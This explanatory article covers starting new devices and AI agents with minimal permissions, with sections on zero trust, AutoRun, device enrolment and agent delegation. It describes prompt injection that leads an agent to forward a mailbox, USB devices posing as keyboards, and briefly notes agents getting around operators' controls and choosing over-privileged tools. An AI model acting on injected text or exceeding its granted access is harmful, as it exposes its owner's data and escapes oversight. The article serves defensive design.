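# Starting new devices and AI agents with limited permissions and raising them only by explicit grant

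## What starting limited means, and how it differs from default trust

A device or piece of software that joins a computer system can receive broad access at once, or it can start with a few permissions and receive more only when someone authorized to grant them does so. For example, when an owner connects a new security camera to a home network by entering the Wi-Fi password, the camera can usually open connections to every machine in the house, including the laptop that holds the tax returns. In a limited set-up, the owner enters the same password, but the router lets the camera connect only to the service that stores its recordings. The owner can watch the video on a phone either way. If an intruder takes over the camera through a flaw in its software, they can go on to attack the laptop in the usual set-up, but in the limited one they can reach only the recording service.

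The same choice now comes up with *AI agents*, which are language models that choose and carry out actions through tools such as file access, email or web services. Agents are harder to limit than cameras. A camera does one job, so somebody can list what it needs, whereas an agent may tidy a folder in the morning and book a train in the afternoon. Agents also act on text, much of it written by strangers. *Prompt injection* is text that an agent reads and wrongly follows as an instruction, such as an instruction in an invoice to forward the whole mailbox to an outside address. An agent that can read mail but not send it cannot carry out that instruction by email.

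### The terms

A *newcomer* is a device or AI agent that has just been added to a system and has no history there. A *permission* is the right to perform one kind of operation on one resource, such as reading one folder or sending video to one address. A newcomer's *baseline* is the set of permissions it holds without requesting them. Under *default trust*, a newcomer receives broad permissions just by joining the system.

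A newcomer that starts limited gains more permissions through a *grant*, a recorded decision by someone entitled to make it. *Elevation* means holding permissions above the baseline through a grant. The *approver* is the person or program that decides on a request for more permissions. A *lease* is a grant that ends automatically at a stated time. The *ceiling* is the set of permissions, or combinations of permissions, that the newcomer may never hold, whoever approves. For the camera, the ceiling might rule out any connection to the laptop.

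Many online services express permissions through an access token, a string of characters that a program sends with each request. The token's *scope* is the named set of permissions it carries, and people often give agents a wider scope than the job requires. An *enforcement point* is the component outside the new device or agent that checks each action and can refuse it. For the camera, it is the router. A privacy setting inside the camera would not qualify, because an intruder who controls the camera also controls the setting.

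### Three principles from 1975

The ideas behind a limited start are half a century old. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, uses an airline as an example. A reservation agent needs to make and cancel bookings for people whose names he can supply. A boarding agent also needs to print the passenger lists for the flights he handles. The airline may want to withhold permission to print these lists from the reservation agent, so that a law enforcement agency's request for one reaches the right level of management. The reservation agent lacks the permission because his job does not need it, not because anyone suspects him of anything.

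Many of the most widely used commercial systems of the time could not stop a determined user from reading everything. Even on systems designed with security in mind, testers kept finding ways in. Since nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight design principles that tend to make flaws fewer and less serious. Three of them matter most when a system admits a new device or agent.

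*Least privilege* is the rule that a program or person holds only the permissions its current job needs. Its main benefit is limiting the damage from an accident or error. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that it also makes misuse of a permission easier to investigate, because only the few programs that held that permission need auditing.

*Fail-safe defaults*, an idea credited to E. Glaser in 1965, means that the system refuses access unless someone has granted it. The argument for it is that mistakes are easier to notice. If an administrator leaves a line out of a list of allowed connections, something legitimate stops working and a user soon complains. If the line is missing from a list of forbidden connections, the system allows a connection it should block, and ordinary use may never reveal the mistake.

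*Complete mediation* requires a check on every access to every object, during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. This requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request. Saltzer and Schroeder were therefore also wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because someone may have withdrawn the permission since.

Starting limited applies all three principles together when a newcomer joins. Any one alone would leave a gap. Least privilege ties permissions to the job, but on the first day the job may still be vague, and an unsure installer has good reason to grant extra permissions. The fail-safe default settles those cases by denying the newcomer any permission that nobody has granted. Neither rule can be enforced if the camera can reach the laptop by a path the router does not check, so complete mediation requires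 the router to check every path.

Saltzer and Schroeder found changing permissions a harder problem than setting them. They asked how to find out whether a user named O'Hara could ever read a certain file. The answer depends on O'Hara's permissions on the file, whether he can change those permissions, whether he can change the list of people who may change them, and so on. The same checks are needed to tell whether a new device's or agent's limits are real. A camera that can log in to the router and edit its rules has no meaningful baseline, and neither does an agent that can rewrite the file containing its own permissions.

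Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary includes a forerunner of the grant, the "prescript", which is a rule that someone must follow before access. It brings in human judgment about whether the access is necessary. They did not regard any of their eight principles as absolute, but they considered a violation a sign of possible trouble and said that builders should review the design.

### Four ways to admit a newcomer

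Organisations and households take several approaches to deciding what a new device or AI agent may do. The table compares four of them.

| Arrangement | What the newcomer can do in its first minute | Who decided that | What changes it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust by location | Reach most of what is on the network | Whoever laid out the network, for all newcomers alike | Someone notices trouble and removes the newcomer, or redesigns the network |
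| Trust on first use | Everything the connection allows, after one acceptance | The person at the first connection, or software acting for that person | A changed key sets off a warning, or someone deletes the stored key |
| Zero trust (NIST SP 800-207) | What the policy allows for that session, given the newcomer's identity and condition | The administrators who wrote the policy, which a program applies to each request | New signals or a new policy, which can raise access as well as lower it |
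| Limited start with explicit grants | What the baseline contains | Whoever set the baseline | A grant adds permissions; expiry or withdrawal removes them |

*Trust by location* is the traditional arrangement in offices and homes. The standard account of its weakness is *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), Special Publication 800-207 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It describes networks that check people and devices at the edge and then give them access to a broad collection of resources. An attacker who gets past the edge can move from machine to machine, which is called lateral movement, and the document lists this among the biggest challenges for US federal agencies. It compares the arrangement to an airport, where passengers pass one checkpoint and then mill about in the departure area, all considered trustworthy because they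 passed it. An AI agent is trusted in the same way when its owner runs it on a work laptop under the owner's own login. It can then do whatever the login allows, although nobody considered what access the agent itself should have.

*Trust on first use* is familiar from SSH, the protocol administrators use to log in to remote computers. Here the newcomer is the server. On the first connection, the user's program displays a fingerprint, a short code derived from the server's public key. If the user accepts, the program stores the key and on later connections warns the user only if the key has changed. PuTTY is a widely used SSH program, and the prompt quoted in its manual section *Verifying the host key (SSH only)* warns that the user has no guarantee that the server is the right computer. An attacker who has secretly redirected the connection would receive the user's password and could then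 log in with it. The user can accept and store the key, connect once without storing it, or cancel.

The manual for SSH Tectia, a commercial SSH product, recommends that the user check the fingerprint with the remote machine's administrator, preferably by telephone. But VanDyke Software, which also sells SSH programs, says that many users accept the key without understanding the message.

Specialists have long disagreed about whether this matters. The blog Financial Cryptography (2008) described both positions. Critics said the scheme leaves the first connection open to anyone who can sit between the two machines, so the user takes a leap of faith. Defenders answered that SSH had worked well for a decade, and that users know a good deal about the machine at the other end, including when its key ought to change. The disagreement depends on what the person at the prompt knows. An administrator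 who installed the server an hour ago can judge a strange fingerprint, but someone setting up a camera from a phone usually cannot and accepts the prompt just to get the camera working.

Trust on first use also checks only a server's identity, while a limited start restricts what the server can do. The stored key shows that today's server is the one the user accepted last month, so a hostile server accepted at the first connection will pass every later check.

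*Zero trust* begins from the assumption that an attacker is already inside the network. Rose and colleagues define it as a collection of ideas for making accurate, least-privilege decisions on each request under that assumption. They give seven tenets:

1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource that needs protection.
2. All communication must be secure wherever it originates, and a place on the organisation's own network earns no trust.
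3. Access covers one resource for one session, with the least privilege the task needs, and does not carry over to another resource.
4. A dynamic policy determines access. It takes in the observable state of the user, the program and the device, and sometimes behaviour or circumstances such as the time of day.
5. The organisation monitors the condition of all its devices and those associated with it, and trusts none of them inherently.
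6. Checks on identity and permission come before access and continue while it lasts.
7. The organisation collects as much information as it can about devices, traffic and requests, and uses it to improve its security.

The document calls these an ideal that an organisation may not fully reach. One of its variants gives every device basic network connectivity at the start and protects only the resources behind it. A hostile new device could still probe the network or flood it with traffic.

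Rose and colleagues describe a system in which a policy engine decides on each request and an enforcement point opens or closes the path. The engine's decision rule, called the trust algorithm, can take two forms. A criteria-based algorithm allows a request only if it meets every condition on a fixed list. A score-based algorithm combines weighted evidence from several sources into a confidence level and allows the request if that level exceeds a threshold. Either form can also consider the requester's history. In one example from the document, an employee in a personnel department normally opens 20 to 30 records a day, and the system raises an alert when the number suddenly passes 100.

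A trust score can rise as well as fall, so a device can gain access without anyone deciding to grant it. For example, a new laptop might install its missing updates, connect from the office during working hours, and cross the threshold for a database it couldn't reach the day before. Rose and colleagues present this flexibility as an advantage because a score adapts faster than rules that administrators edit by hand. Google's tiers of device trust follow similar reasoning.

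A limited start with explicit grants differs in that good signals alone never add a permission, though signals can still count against a newcomer and an approver can consult them. Someone with the authority to do so must decide that this newcomer should have these permissions, and a record of the decision must remain. The distinction is not always sharp. An approver may be a program, and an administrator who sets a threshold has, in a sense, decided in advance about every device that will cross it. But the administrator may never have heard of a particular laptop that crosses it, while a grant specifies the newcomer, the permissions and the approver.

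The two arrangements can also work together. Zero trust can check every request against a policy, while grants determine what the policy allows. Rose and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an outside contractor owns and manages an organisation's heating and lighting systems. The organisation gives these systems the internet access they need but hides its own resources from them. *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (Borchert, Howell and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 example systems that NIST built from commercial products with 24 collaborators. These builds show that organisations can assemble such systems, but not how many intrusions the systems prevent.

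### What default trust has cost: AutoRun

Windows once gave removable media very broad permissions by default. Its AutoRun feature started programs automatically when someone inserted a disc or plugged in a drive. According to The Register's *Malware abusing Windows Autorun plummets* (2011), the feature was meant for convenience. But the computer's owner had made no decision about the program, so whoever had last written to the drive could choose what ran. Several families of malware, including Conficker, did much of their spreading this way. Microsoft later withdrew the feature from USB drives, which produced a rare set of before-and-after figures.

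Microsoft changed the default in stages. Its *AutoRun changes in Windows 7* (2009) announced in April that the next version of Windows would restrict AutoRun, and in August the company offered the same restriction as a download for older versions. The download left most of the problem in place. According to eWeek's *Autorun Malware Declined Since Update*, Microsoft's tools still counted 1.8 million infections in June 2010. The download helped only owners who knew about the danger and acted on it, whereas a default also reaches people who do neither. In February 2011 Microsoft therefore began to switch the feature off automatically on Windows XP and Vista.

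Microsoft's *Deeper insight into the Security Advisory 967940 update* (2011) explains part of the delay. AutoRun was a documented feature that worked as intended, so it did not fit the company's idea of a security flaw. The update left AutoRun on for CDs and DVDs. Microsoft had seen no malicious software in circulation that used discs this way, and thought such software was less likely to spread widely because people burn discs less often than they plug in drives.

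The results came from the Malicious Software Removal Tool, a program that scans Windows computers for known infections. Microsoft's *Autorun-Related Malware Declines and the June 2011 Security Bulletin Release* (2011) reported that infections per scanned computer in May 2011 were 59 percent lower than in 2010 on XP and 74 percent lower on Vista. The Register reported 1.3 million fewer infections in the three months after the change than in the three months before.

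The figures are more persuasive when broken down by version, because some versions did not change in February. eWeek gave the declines for the versions that received the update, and Threatpost's *AutoRun Infections Plummet Following Upgrade* added two versions that did not receive it.

| Windows version | What happened in February 2011 | Change in infections |
|---|---|---|
| XP Service Pack 3 | AutoRun restricted | down 62% |
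| Vista Service Pack 1 | AutoRun restricted | down 68% |
| Vista Service Pack 2 | AutoRun restricted | down 82% |
| XP Service Pack 2 | No update | little change |
| Windows 7 | None; already restricted | little change |

A general decline in this kind of malicious software in early 2011 should have lowered the figures in the last two rows too. The comparison is still weaker than an experiment, because nobody assigned computers to the groups at random, and people who stay on an outdated version of Windows probably differ from those who update. The tool also finds only the infections it recognises. Even so, without the change of default, it is hard to explain why infections fell this much on the updated versions and changed little on the others.

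Tightening the default also benefited other people's computers, because a permissive default on one computer had been a source of infection for its neighbours. *Autorun infections drop after Microsoft security update* (l33tdawg, 2011) relayed Microsoft's observation that attempts to infect already protected machines had dropped too. *Windows XP, Vista AutoRun update reduces malware infections by 82%* (Keizer) quoted a Microsoft official, who attributed the overall decline to fewer systems trying to spread the malware.

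Some infections continued because the same malware families had other ways of spreading. Microsoft still attributed more than a third of malware spread in the first half of 2011 to AutoRun. Dark Reading's *Report on infected Windows machines worldwide also highlights slack patching practices* gave the split as more than 25 percent through USB devices and 17 percent through networks. That half-year includes the weeks before the update, so the share doesn't measure how well the restriction worked.

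A restrictive default also does not block paths its designers did not know about. iTnews' *Microsoft looks into malware spreading via USB* described a suspected flaw in how Windows handled shortcut files. A malicious shortcut on a USB device could install software without any action by the user, even with AutoRun turned off.

### USB devices that pose as keyboards

Restricting AutoRun did not remove a more basic form of default trust. When someone plugs in a USB device, the device sends the computer a description of itself, including its class, such as storage or keyboard. The computer loads a suitable driver. Desktop systems have traditionally then started using the device without asking for approval, although nothing in the exchange proves that the description is accurate.

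An attacker can exploit this with a device that looks like a memory stick but identifies itself to the computer as a keyboard. Its keystrokes then have the same permissions as the logged-in user's. Within seconds, it can open a command window and enter a command to download a program. Scanning the stick's files for viruses would not help, because the attack doesn't need any files on the stick.

AutoRun gave a drive permission to start a program. A device posing as a keyboard gets broader permission, to do whatever the user could do by typing, because the computer accepts its claim to be a keyboard without checking. Under a limited start, the computer would ignore a new keyboard until the owner confirms it, for example by typing on it a code shown on the screen. A device that can't read the screen couldn't enter the code. This is harder on a desktop computer with nothing else attached, because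 the owner needs a working keyboard to approve anything. Someone therefore has to choose carefully what is allowed before the first grant.

### The case for default trust

People adopted default trust partly out of carelessness, but also because it saves work during setup, when owners have the least patience. A camera that can reach everything will connect to the recorder, the phone and the update server without any configuration. One that can reach only a single service may fail in ways its owner cannot diagnose, and some owners will return it. Manufacturers pay for the support calls and returns, so they have good reason to ship products that work without configuration. Easier setup also speeds adoption, which benefits users if the product is good for them.

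Starting with limited permissions has drawbacks. Keizer reported Microsoft's warning that, after the AutoRun update, users of some USB drives would no longer see the message offering to install the software on them and would have to start the installation themselves. Rose and colleagues expect a tuning phase in any zero trust deployment, in which the system wrongly refuses legitimate requests until administrators correct the rules. They also warn that constantly asking people to prove their identity makes a system hard to use. Saltzer and Schroeder had made ease of use one of their eight principles because people must apply protection routinely and correctly for it to work. If a limited start drives an owner to switch the limits off, the owner ends up with default trust and a false sense of safety. Limits also hold back honest newcomers, which matters most in deciding how long the limits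 should last.

Default trust is defensible where a newcomer can reach little of value and its owner would bear any loss. For example, a lamp on a network of only lamps hardly needs someone to approve its permissions. The argument weakens quickly outside such cases, because the people who benefit from the convenience tend not to be the ones who bear the loss. AutoRun saved the user a few clicks, but part of the damage fell on the next computer the drive was plugged into. Microsoft's figures do not count the people who never found the installer on their new drive, so they do not allow an exact comparison of the saving and the damage. But the inconvenience the company warned about was having to install software manually, and it published a tool that let customers restore the old behaviour.

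Withdrawing trust later is also harder than withholding it at the start, before a newcomer has come to rely on it. Twenty-two months passed between the announcement for Windows 7 and the automatic update for older versions, and by then people and products relied on the feature. Saltzer and Schroeder described the same problem on a smaller scale, noting that taking away access while someone is using it can severely disrupt their work.

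Default trust is more convenient for AI agents than for devices, and also riskier. An agent with broad access can take on an unforeseen task without stopping to ask for permission, which is much of the reason for having one. But an attacker who succeeds with a single prompt injection can use every permission the agent holds against its owner, including those the current task doesn't need.

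## Enrolling a new device or agent

Enrolment establishes which device or agent has arrived and who is responsible for it. It should give the device or agent a way to prove its identity later, and almost nothing else. Identity and access depend on different evidence. A serial number and a purchase order can show whether a camera is the one the company bought, but not whether it should reach the payroll server. If a single step settles both, whoever unpacks the deliveries also decides what can reach the payroll server, probably without realising it.

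A new device or agent needs some access before it is enrolled, because it has to exchange messages with the system that enrols it. A careful design limits its access to that exchange.

### A device, step by step

*Bootstrapping Remote Secure Key Infrastructure (BRSKI)* (Pritikin, Richardson and colleagues, 2021) is a proposed internet standard, RFC 8995. It defines a protocol for enrolling equipment that is shipped straight from a warehouse to the place where it will run, without anyone configuring it on the way. The protocol is mainly for internet providers and large organisations. The network and the device must each identify the other and decide whether the device should join.

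Both sides rely on certificates, which are signed statements that a particular public key belongs to a particular name. The device keeps the matching private key and can prove it has the key by signing a fresh message, without revealing the key itself.

Suppose a company orders a camera for a branch office. Enrolment runs as follows:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer installs a certificate that contains the camera's serial number and, normally, the address of the manufacturer's signing service. This certificate is meant to last for the life of the camera.
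2. At the branch, the camera finds a join proxy, a nearby device that relays messages to the company's *registrar*. The registrar is the program that decides which devices may join. In most cases the camera has no other connection yet.
3. The camera proves that it holds the private key for its factory certificate. The registrar checks that it accepts this manufacturer, and it can check whether the company was expecting this serial number. The camera accepts the registrar's own certificate only provisionally, because it can't judge it yet.
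4. The camera asks to join and includes a random number made for this one request. The registrar sends the request to the manufacturer, along with the company's identity. If the manufacturer accepts the company's claim to the camera, it signs a *voucher* that contains the serial number, the random number and a certificate for the company's network.
5. The registrar examines the voucher and can consult the manufacturer's log of previous owners for signs of tampering. If it is satisfied, it passes the voucher on. The camera checks the signature and the random number, and from then on it trusts the registrar.
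6. The camera can now request a local certificate, which the company issues and which identifies the camera on the company's network.

The voucher replaces trust on first use, in which the device would obey the first registrar to contact it. Pritikin and colleagues compare such a device to a duckling that takes the first thing it sees for its mother, which may be a hungry wolf. An SSH user who sees an unfamiliar fingerprint can telephone an administrator, but a camera can't, so it must rely on the manufacturer's signature to verify the registrar.

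How much that signature proves depends on the manufacturer's checks. Pritikin and colleagues explain that at the lowest security level, the manufacturer may sign a voucher for any network that requests one and only log the claim. At the highest level, it checks sales records to confirm that the customer owns the device. Two products that support BRSKI can therefore offer very different protection against theft or diversion.

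The manufacturer also keeps some control over the device after the sale. A new owner needs a new voucher, and the protocol doesn't allow a transfer without the manufacturer's authorisation. If the manufacturer closes its signing service, a second-hand camera may be impossible to enrol this way. A company can collect vouchers in advance for sites with no outside connection, but those vouchers lack the random number, so they either need an accurate clock to expire or never expire.

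The enrolment sequence doesn't produce an access list, because Pritikin and colleagues left network access control outside the protocol. The company has to decide separately what the camera may reach and attach that decision to the identity in the local certificate. The first list might allow only the recording service. A manufacturer usage description, a file in which the maker lists the connections a device needs, can serve as a draft. Until somebody approves a list, the router should refuse everything except enrolment traffic.

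### How NIST built and tested device enrolment

*Trusted Internet of Things (IoT) Device Network-Layer Onboarding and Lifecycle Management* (Marron, Fagan and colleagues, 2025) gives practical guidance on enrolling devices. NIST published the final version in November 2025 as Special Publication 1800-36. Contributors included Michael Richardson, one of BRSKI's designers, and people from chip makers, network companies and security firms, among them Silicon Labs, NXP, CableLabs and Aruba. The guide also covers Wi-Fi Easy Connect, in which the owner typically scans a code on the device instead of typing a password into it.

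The aim is to give each device its own network credential, as NIST explained in a bulletin about the project. With a home Wi-Fi password, by contrast, every device uses the same password, so an owner who wants to shut out one camera has to change it and reconnect everything else.

One volume of the guide, by Dolan, Haefner and colleagues (2025), covers functional demonstrations, which test whether the example systems perform the intended steps. These tests can show that enrolment works with real products but, as with NIST's zero trust builds, they cannot show how many intrusions it prevents.

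Nick Allott, a contributor quoted by the IoT Security Foundation, described a way to assess a device's security before enrolment and keep assessing it afterwards. A device whose score falls below a threshold is removed from the network. This is compatible with starting devices with limited permissions, because the score can only remove access.

### An agent, step by step

An AI agent has no factory certificate. The organisation that deploys it usually assembles it from a model, instructions and tools, so the model's developer can't vouch for the result. Several copies may also run at once. The organisation therefore has to create the agent's identity itself.

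The person who wants the agent first files a record of its purpose and who will be responsible for it. An administrator approves the record and creates an identity that no other agent or person uses. The platform that runs the agent then checks which program is running and issues it a credential. The platform can do this with SPIFFE, a framework for giving running programs cryptographic identities. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists SPIFFE among the standards NIST is considering for agents.

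At this point the agent can prove its identity, but it should not yet have access to any mailbox or folder. An administrator can test this by having the agent try to open a folder before anyone has granted it access. If the folder opens, the agent received some permission along with its identity, perhaps because the system adds every new account to a group that can read shared files.

A camera can verify its owner's network by checking the signature on a BRSKI voucher, but an agent has no equally reliable way to tell its owner's instructions from a prompt injection. Enrolment cannot fix this weakness and can only limit the access that a misled agent could misuse.

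### Whose permissions does the agent use?

The simplest way to connect an agent is for a user to give it a password or access token, which it uses to log in as that person. This takes seconds, needs no administrator and works with services that weren't designed for agents. But the agent can then reach everything the user can, and the services record its actions as the user's own.

Fisher (2026) warned against the practice in *Back to the Future*, a post on NIST's security blog. Fisher's first objection, according to the Japanese trade publication @IT in *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, was that it is hard to establish afterwards who carried out an operation. For a bank transfer or the sharing of a medical record, this is a legal problem as well as a security one.

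An agent can instead act under its own identity and permissions. This suits a job that runs at night with no user present, such as checking that backups finished. The logs show which agent acted, and an administrator can suspend it without locking out a person. But if several people use the same agent, someone who isn't allowed to open a folder can ask the agent to open it for them, and the file server will allow the request because it checks only the agent's permissions. Security specialists call this the *confused deputy* problem.

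The remaining choice is delegation, in which the agent keeps its own identity but acts on behalf of a particular user. Each request then identifies both of them, and the system allows only what both may do:

effective permissions = the user's permissions ∩ the agent's permissions

The symbol ∩ means the intersection, the items that appear in both lists. For example, Dana is an accountant who uses an agent that also works for the legal department. Dana can read and change the Invoices folder, and can read the Suppliers and Payroll folders. The agent can read Invoices, Suppliers and Contracts.

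| Permission | Agent borrows Dana's login | Agent acts under its own identity | Agent acts on Dana's behalf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read Invoices | yes | yes | yes |
| Change Invoices | yes | no | no |
| Read Suppliers | yes | yes | yes |
| Read Payroll | yes | no | no |
| Read Contracts | no | yes | no |

If the agent uses Dana's login, a successful prompt injection could expose Payroll, which the agent doesn't need for its work. If it uses its own identity, it could show Dana the contracts, which she isn't allowed to see. If it acts on her behalf, it can read Invoices and Suppliers, which is enough to match bills to the companies that sent them.

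Red Hat, a software company, built a demonstration of this rule. One test user, Bob, could open three of five documents himself, but only two through an agent limited to finance and engineering, because that limit excluded administrative documents. A separate policy program made the decisions, so the agents never handled the permissions themselves. The demonstration also refused any agent request made without a user. That is a safe default, but it would block the nightly backup check unless the organisation enrolled that agent to act without a user.

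The rule restricts an agent only if the agent's own list is short. Another of Red Hat's agents had access to every department, so when it acted for Bob, a prompt injection could reach everything Bob can. A broad agent list also lets permissions grow unnoticed. If Dana moves to a job that includes access to Contracts, the agent can read Contracts for her from that day, without anyone deciding that it should. Even a small intersection leaves some room for harm, because an agent that may read invoices and send email for Dana can still send invoices to the wrong person.

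For work that a person starts, delegation is the best of these arrangements because it limits the agent and keeps the user's name in the record. It requires services that can recognise two identities in one request. Where a service can't, giving the agent a separate account with few permissions is usually safer than giving it the user's password.

### What the enrolment record must hold

An identity is of little use if nobody can find out which device or agent it belongs to. Microsoft recommends giving each agent its own identity, with a named owner and a stated purpose. SPR, a consultancy, adds the agent's version and dates for review and expiry. Devices need the same fields, with the firmware version in place of the agent version.

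| Field | What it is for | What happens later if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Identifies who answers for the newcomer and for requests on its behalf | In an incident, nobody knows who may switch it off or what will break |
| Purpose | Gives approvers something to compare requests with | An excessive request looks much like a reasonable one |
| Software or model version | Fixes what the organisation actually approved | Nobody can list the newcomers affected by a flaw, and a replacement model inherits its predecessor's approval |
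| Expiry date | Ends the enrolment unless someone renews it | The identity outlives the project and remains available to an intruder |

Microsoft describes how an agent can end up with too many permissions when its purpose is missing or vague. A team gives the agent a broad reading role because its first task is only to look for problems. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems too and adds write permission, again more broadly than necessary. Each step seems small, and without a stated purpose to check against, nobody notices that the agent's job has changed.

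The version field is harder to maintain for agents than for cameras. A supplier may replace the model behind a service without changing the service's name, and a change to the instructions can alter an agent's behaviour as much as new software would. SPR notes that some organisations keep one record for the approved design and another for each running copy. This takes more work, but it lets them stop one misbehaving copy without stopping the others.

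A device's factory certificate is permanent so that a later owner can enrol the device. The current owner's record must therefore include an expiry date for the enrolment. The owner should receive a warning before that date, because an enrolment that lapses without notice can stop a service people depend on.

For agents, the record should also state whether the agent acts for itself or for a user. Microsoft warns that investigations stall when nobody has settled this in advance. The logs may show which tool the agent used but not who authorised the action.

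### Official guidance in 2026

Official guidance finalized in 2026 covers credentials more fully than agents. In September, NIST (2026) announced the final version of Internal Report 8587, on protecting access tokens from forgery and theft. The report, written with CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, applies to automated services as well as people. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes one of the report's examples, in which foreign attackers used a stolen signing key to forge tokens and took more than 60,000 emails from one government agency. Anyone who holds such a key can create credentials for users or agents that were never enrolled, so the key needs stronger protection than any single credential it signs.

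NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency also issued ten voluntary practices for AI incidents. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, they cover agents that, without being told to, act to get around their operators' controls during training and evaluation. The guidance refers to Internal Report 8587, but it is for developers handling incidents, not organisations enrolling agents.

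NIST's most direct advice on agent identity is an October blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have an identity distinct from the people and systems it serves, a link back to whoever launched it, and access that is minimal, temporary and revocable. The tenets are not a formal standard, and NIST acknowledges that existing technology doesn't meet all of them.

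The rest is at an earlier stage. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues, which NIST released as a draft in February, consists largely of questions. One is how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. The proposed project covers agents inside organisations and sets aside agents that arrive from untrusted outside sources. The paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In November, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still listed the project as soliciting comments, with a draft project description to come. (NIST now writes "SI", for super intelligence, where it used to write "AI", because of a presidential order.)

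NIST plans to finish its work on agents with a practice guide like the one for devices. The final version of the device guide came almost three years after the preliminary draft, which was open for comment until February 2023. Organisations enrolling agents now will probably have to rely on the token guidance, the blog posts and suppliers' advice for some time.

### How enrolment fails

Shared keys are an old problem that agents make worse. A team creates one key for a service, and every new agent uses it because it already works. The team then can't tell the agents apart in the logs, and an intruder who steals the key from one agent gains the access of all of them. SPR points out that suspending one agent without interrupting the others also becomes hard, so the team has a reason to delay when it should act quickly. @IT's account of the NIST post adds that such keys are often stored unencrypted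 in settings files and logs. An agent that can read those files may find a key to something it was not meant to reach.

Some agents never enrol. An employee installs one on a laptop, and it runs under the employee's own account. @IT reports that a central register has trouble tracking such agents. A file server that accepts only registered identities won't stop them, because they use the employee's registered identity. An organisation can look for signs such as an account that opens hundreds of files a minute, but a slow agent may look much like a busy person. Making registration quick probably helps more than forbidding agents, since employees who expect a three-week wait have good reason not to ask.

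The most basic mistake is to treat authentication as authorization. Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines whether to allow it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, stresses that an agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a particular action. A company makes this mistake with devices when it lets anything with a local certificate, such as a camera, reach the whole network by default, however strict the identity check.

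With agents the mistake is harder to see, because a request can pass through several programs. If the first program checks the user and the later ones assume that check covered everything, an agent can obtain a document the user is not allowed to read. Microsoft advises every service to check the identity, role and scope again on each call. These checks are needed because a prompt injection can make an enrolled agent with a valid credential forward a mailbox to a stranger.

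## Choosing the starting permissions

A newly enrolled device or agent can prove its identity but do nothing else, so someone has to write its baseline, the list of what it may do without asking. An intruder or a prompt injection can use any permission on the list that the work doesn't need. But if the list is too short, the work stops, and whoever has to restart it is tempted to grant overly broad permissions. *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, describes a common mistake in which teams widen an agent's permissions after an access error without checking whether the attempt was legitimate, and never take the extra permissions back.

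Four steps produce a reasonable list:

1. List the first tasks, meaning the jobs the newcomer will do in its first few weeks. Jobs it might do one day can wait for a grant.
2. For each task, list the operations it needs and the resource each one touches. "Read the issues in this repository" is precise enough, and "use GitHub" is not.
3. Remove every permission that no task uses. Permissions often come in bundles, so this can mean choosing a different token or a smaller role.
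4. Check whether any of the remaining permissions are dangerous together.

For agents, the second step should also cover what a tool returns. Surapani and colleagues treat the amount of data that reaches the model as something to limit separately. An agent that looks up a delivery address, for example, doesn't need the rest of the customer's record.

The third step is easy to skip because an unneeded permission causes no visible trouble. In a camera, it usually goes unused until someone breaks in, but an agent may use it during normal work. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a test of 11 agents with 544 scenarios in which a less powerful tool would have been enough. Six of the agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30 percent of cases.

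### Devices: the maker's list and how to test it

A device with one job makes few kinds of connection, and its maker knows what they are. RFC 8520, a 2019 internet standard, defines how the maker can publish them in a manufacturer usage description (MUD) file. The device announces the file's web address when it joins the network, or carries the address in its factory certificate. A program on the network, the MUD manager, fetches the file, checks the maker's signature and turns the contents into rules for the router. The router then blocks any connection the file does not permit, except local name lookups and clock checks.

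The real file is structured text for machines. In simplified form, a profile for the camera might contain three rules:

| Who starts the connection | Other end | Protocol and port |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | recordings.example.com | TCP 443 |
| Camera | updates.example.com | TCP 443 |
| The recorder that the owner has designated as the camera's controller | Camera | TCP 554 |

The laptop with the tax returns is not in the table, so the camera can't open a connection to it. The last rule lets a maker allow for equipment it has never seen. The file refers to "the controller", and the owner's network fills in which machine that is.

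The owner shouldn't adopt a MUD file unchecked, because a maker that earns money from usage data can list an advertising or analytics server alongside the recording service. The owner can't tell from the file which of them the camera needs. Many devices also come without a MUD file.

An owner can find out which destinations a device needs by blocking them and seeing what breaks. In *Blocking without Breaking*, Mandalari, Dubois and colleagues (2021) automated the ordinary functions of 31 home devices, blocked internet destinations, and checked whether the functions still worked. Sixteen of the devices had at least one destination they could do without, and one device had 11. Every destination belonging to an unrelated third party was unnecessary. Some destinations run by the maker or its hosting companies were necessary and others were not, so a rule such as "allow the maker, block everyone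 else" would have allowed some needless traffic and broken some devices.

The result supports a short list for about half of the devices and changes little for the rest. Such tests can also make a list too short. A server that delivers security updates may be inactive during a week of testing, and an owner who blocks it will notice no difference until the device needs an update.

### An agent that summarises GitHub issues

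An agent's needs change with each task, so no maker can publish such a list for it. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, describe a user who asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 that the work is done. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, but do nothing else in the user's account. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent should have different permissions, and by then it has read text that strangers may have written.

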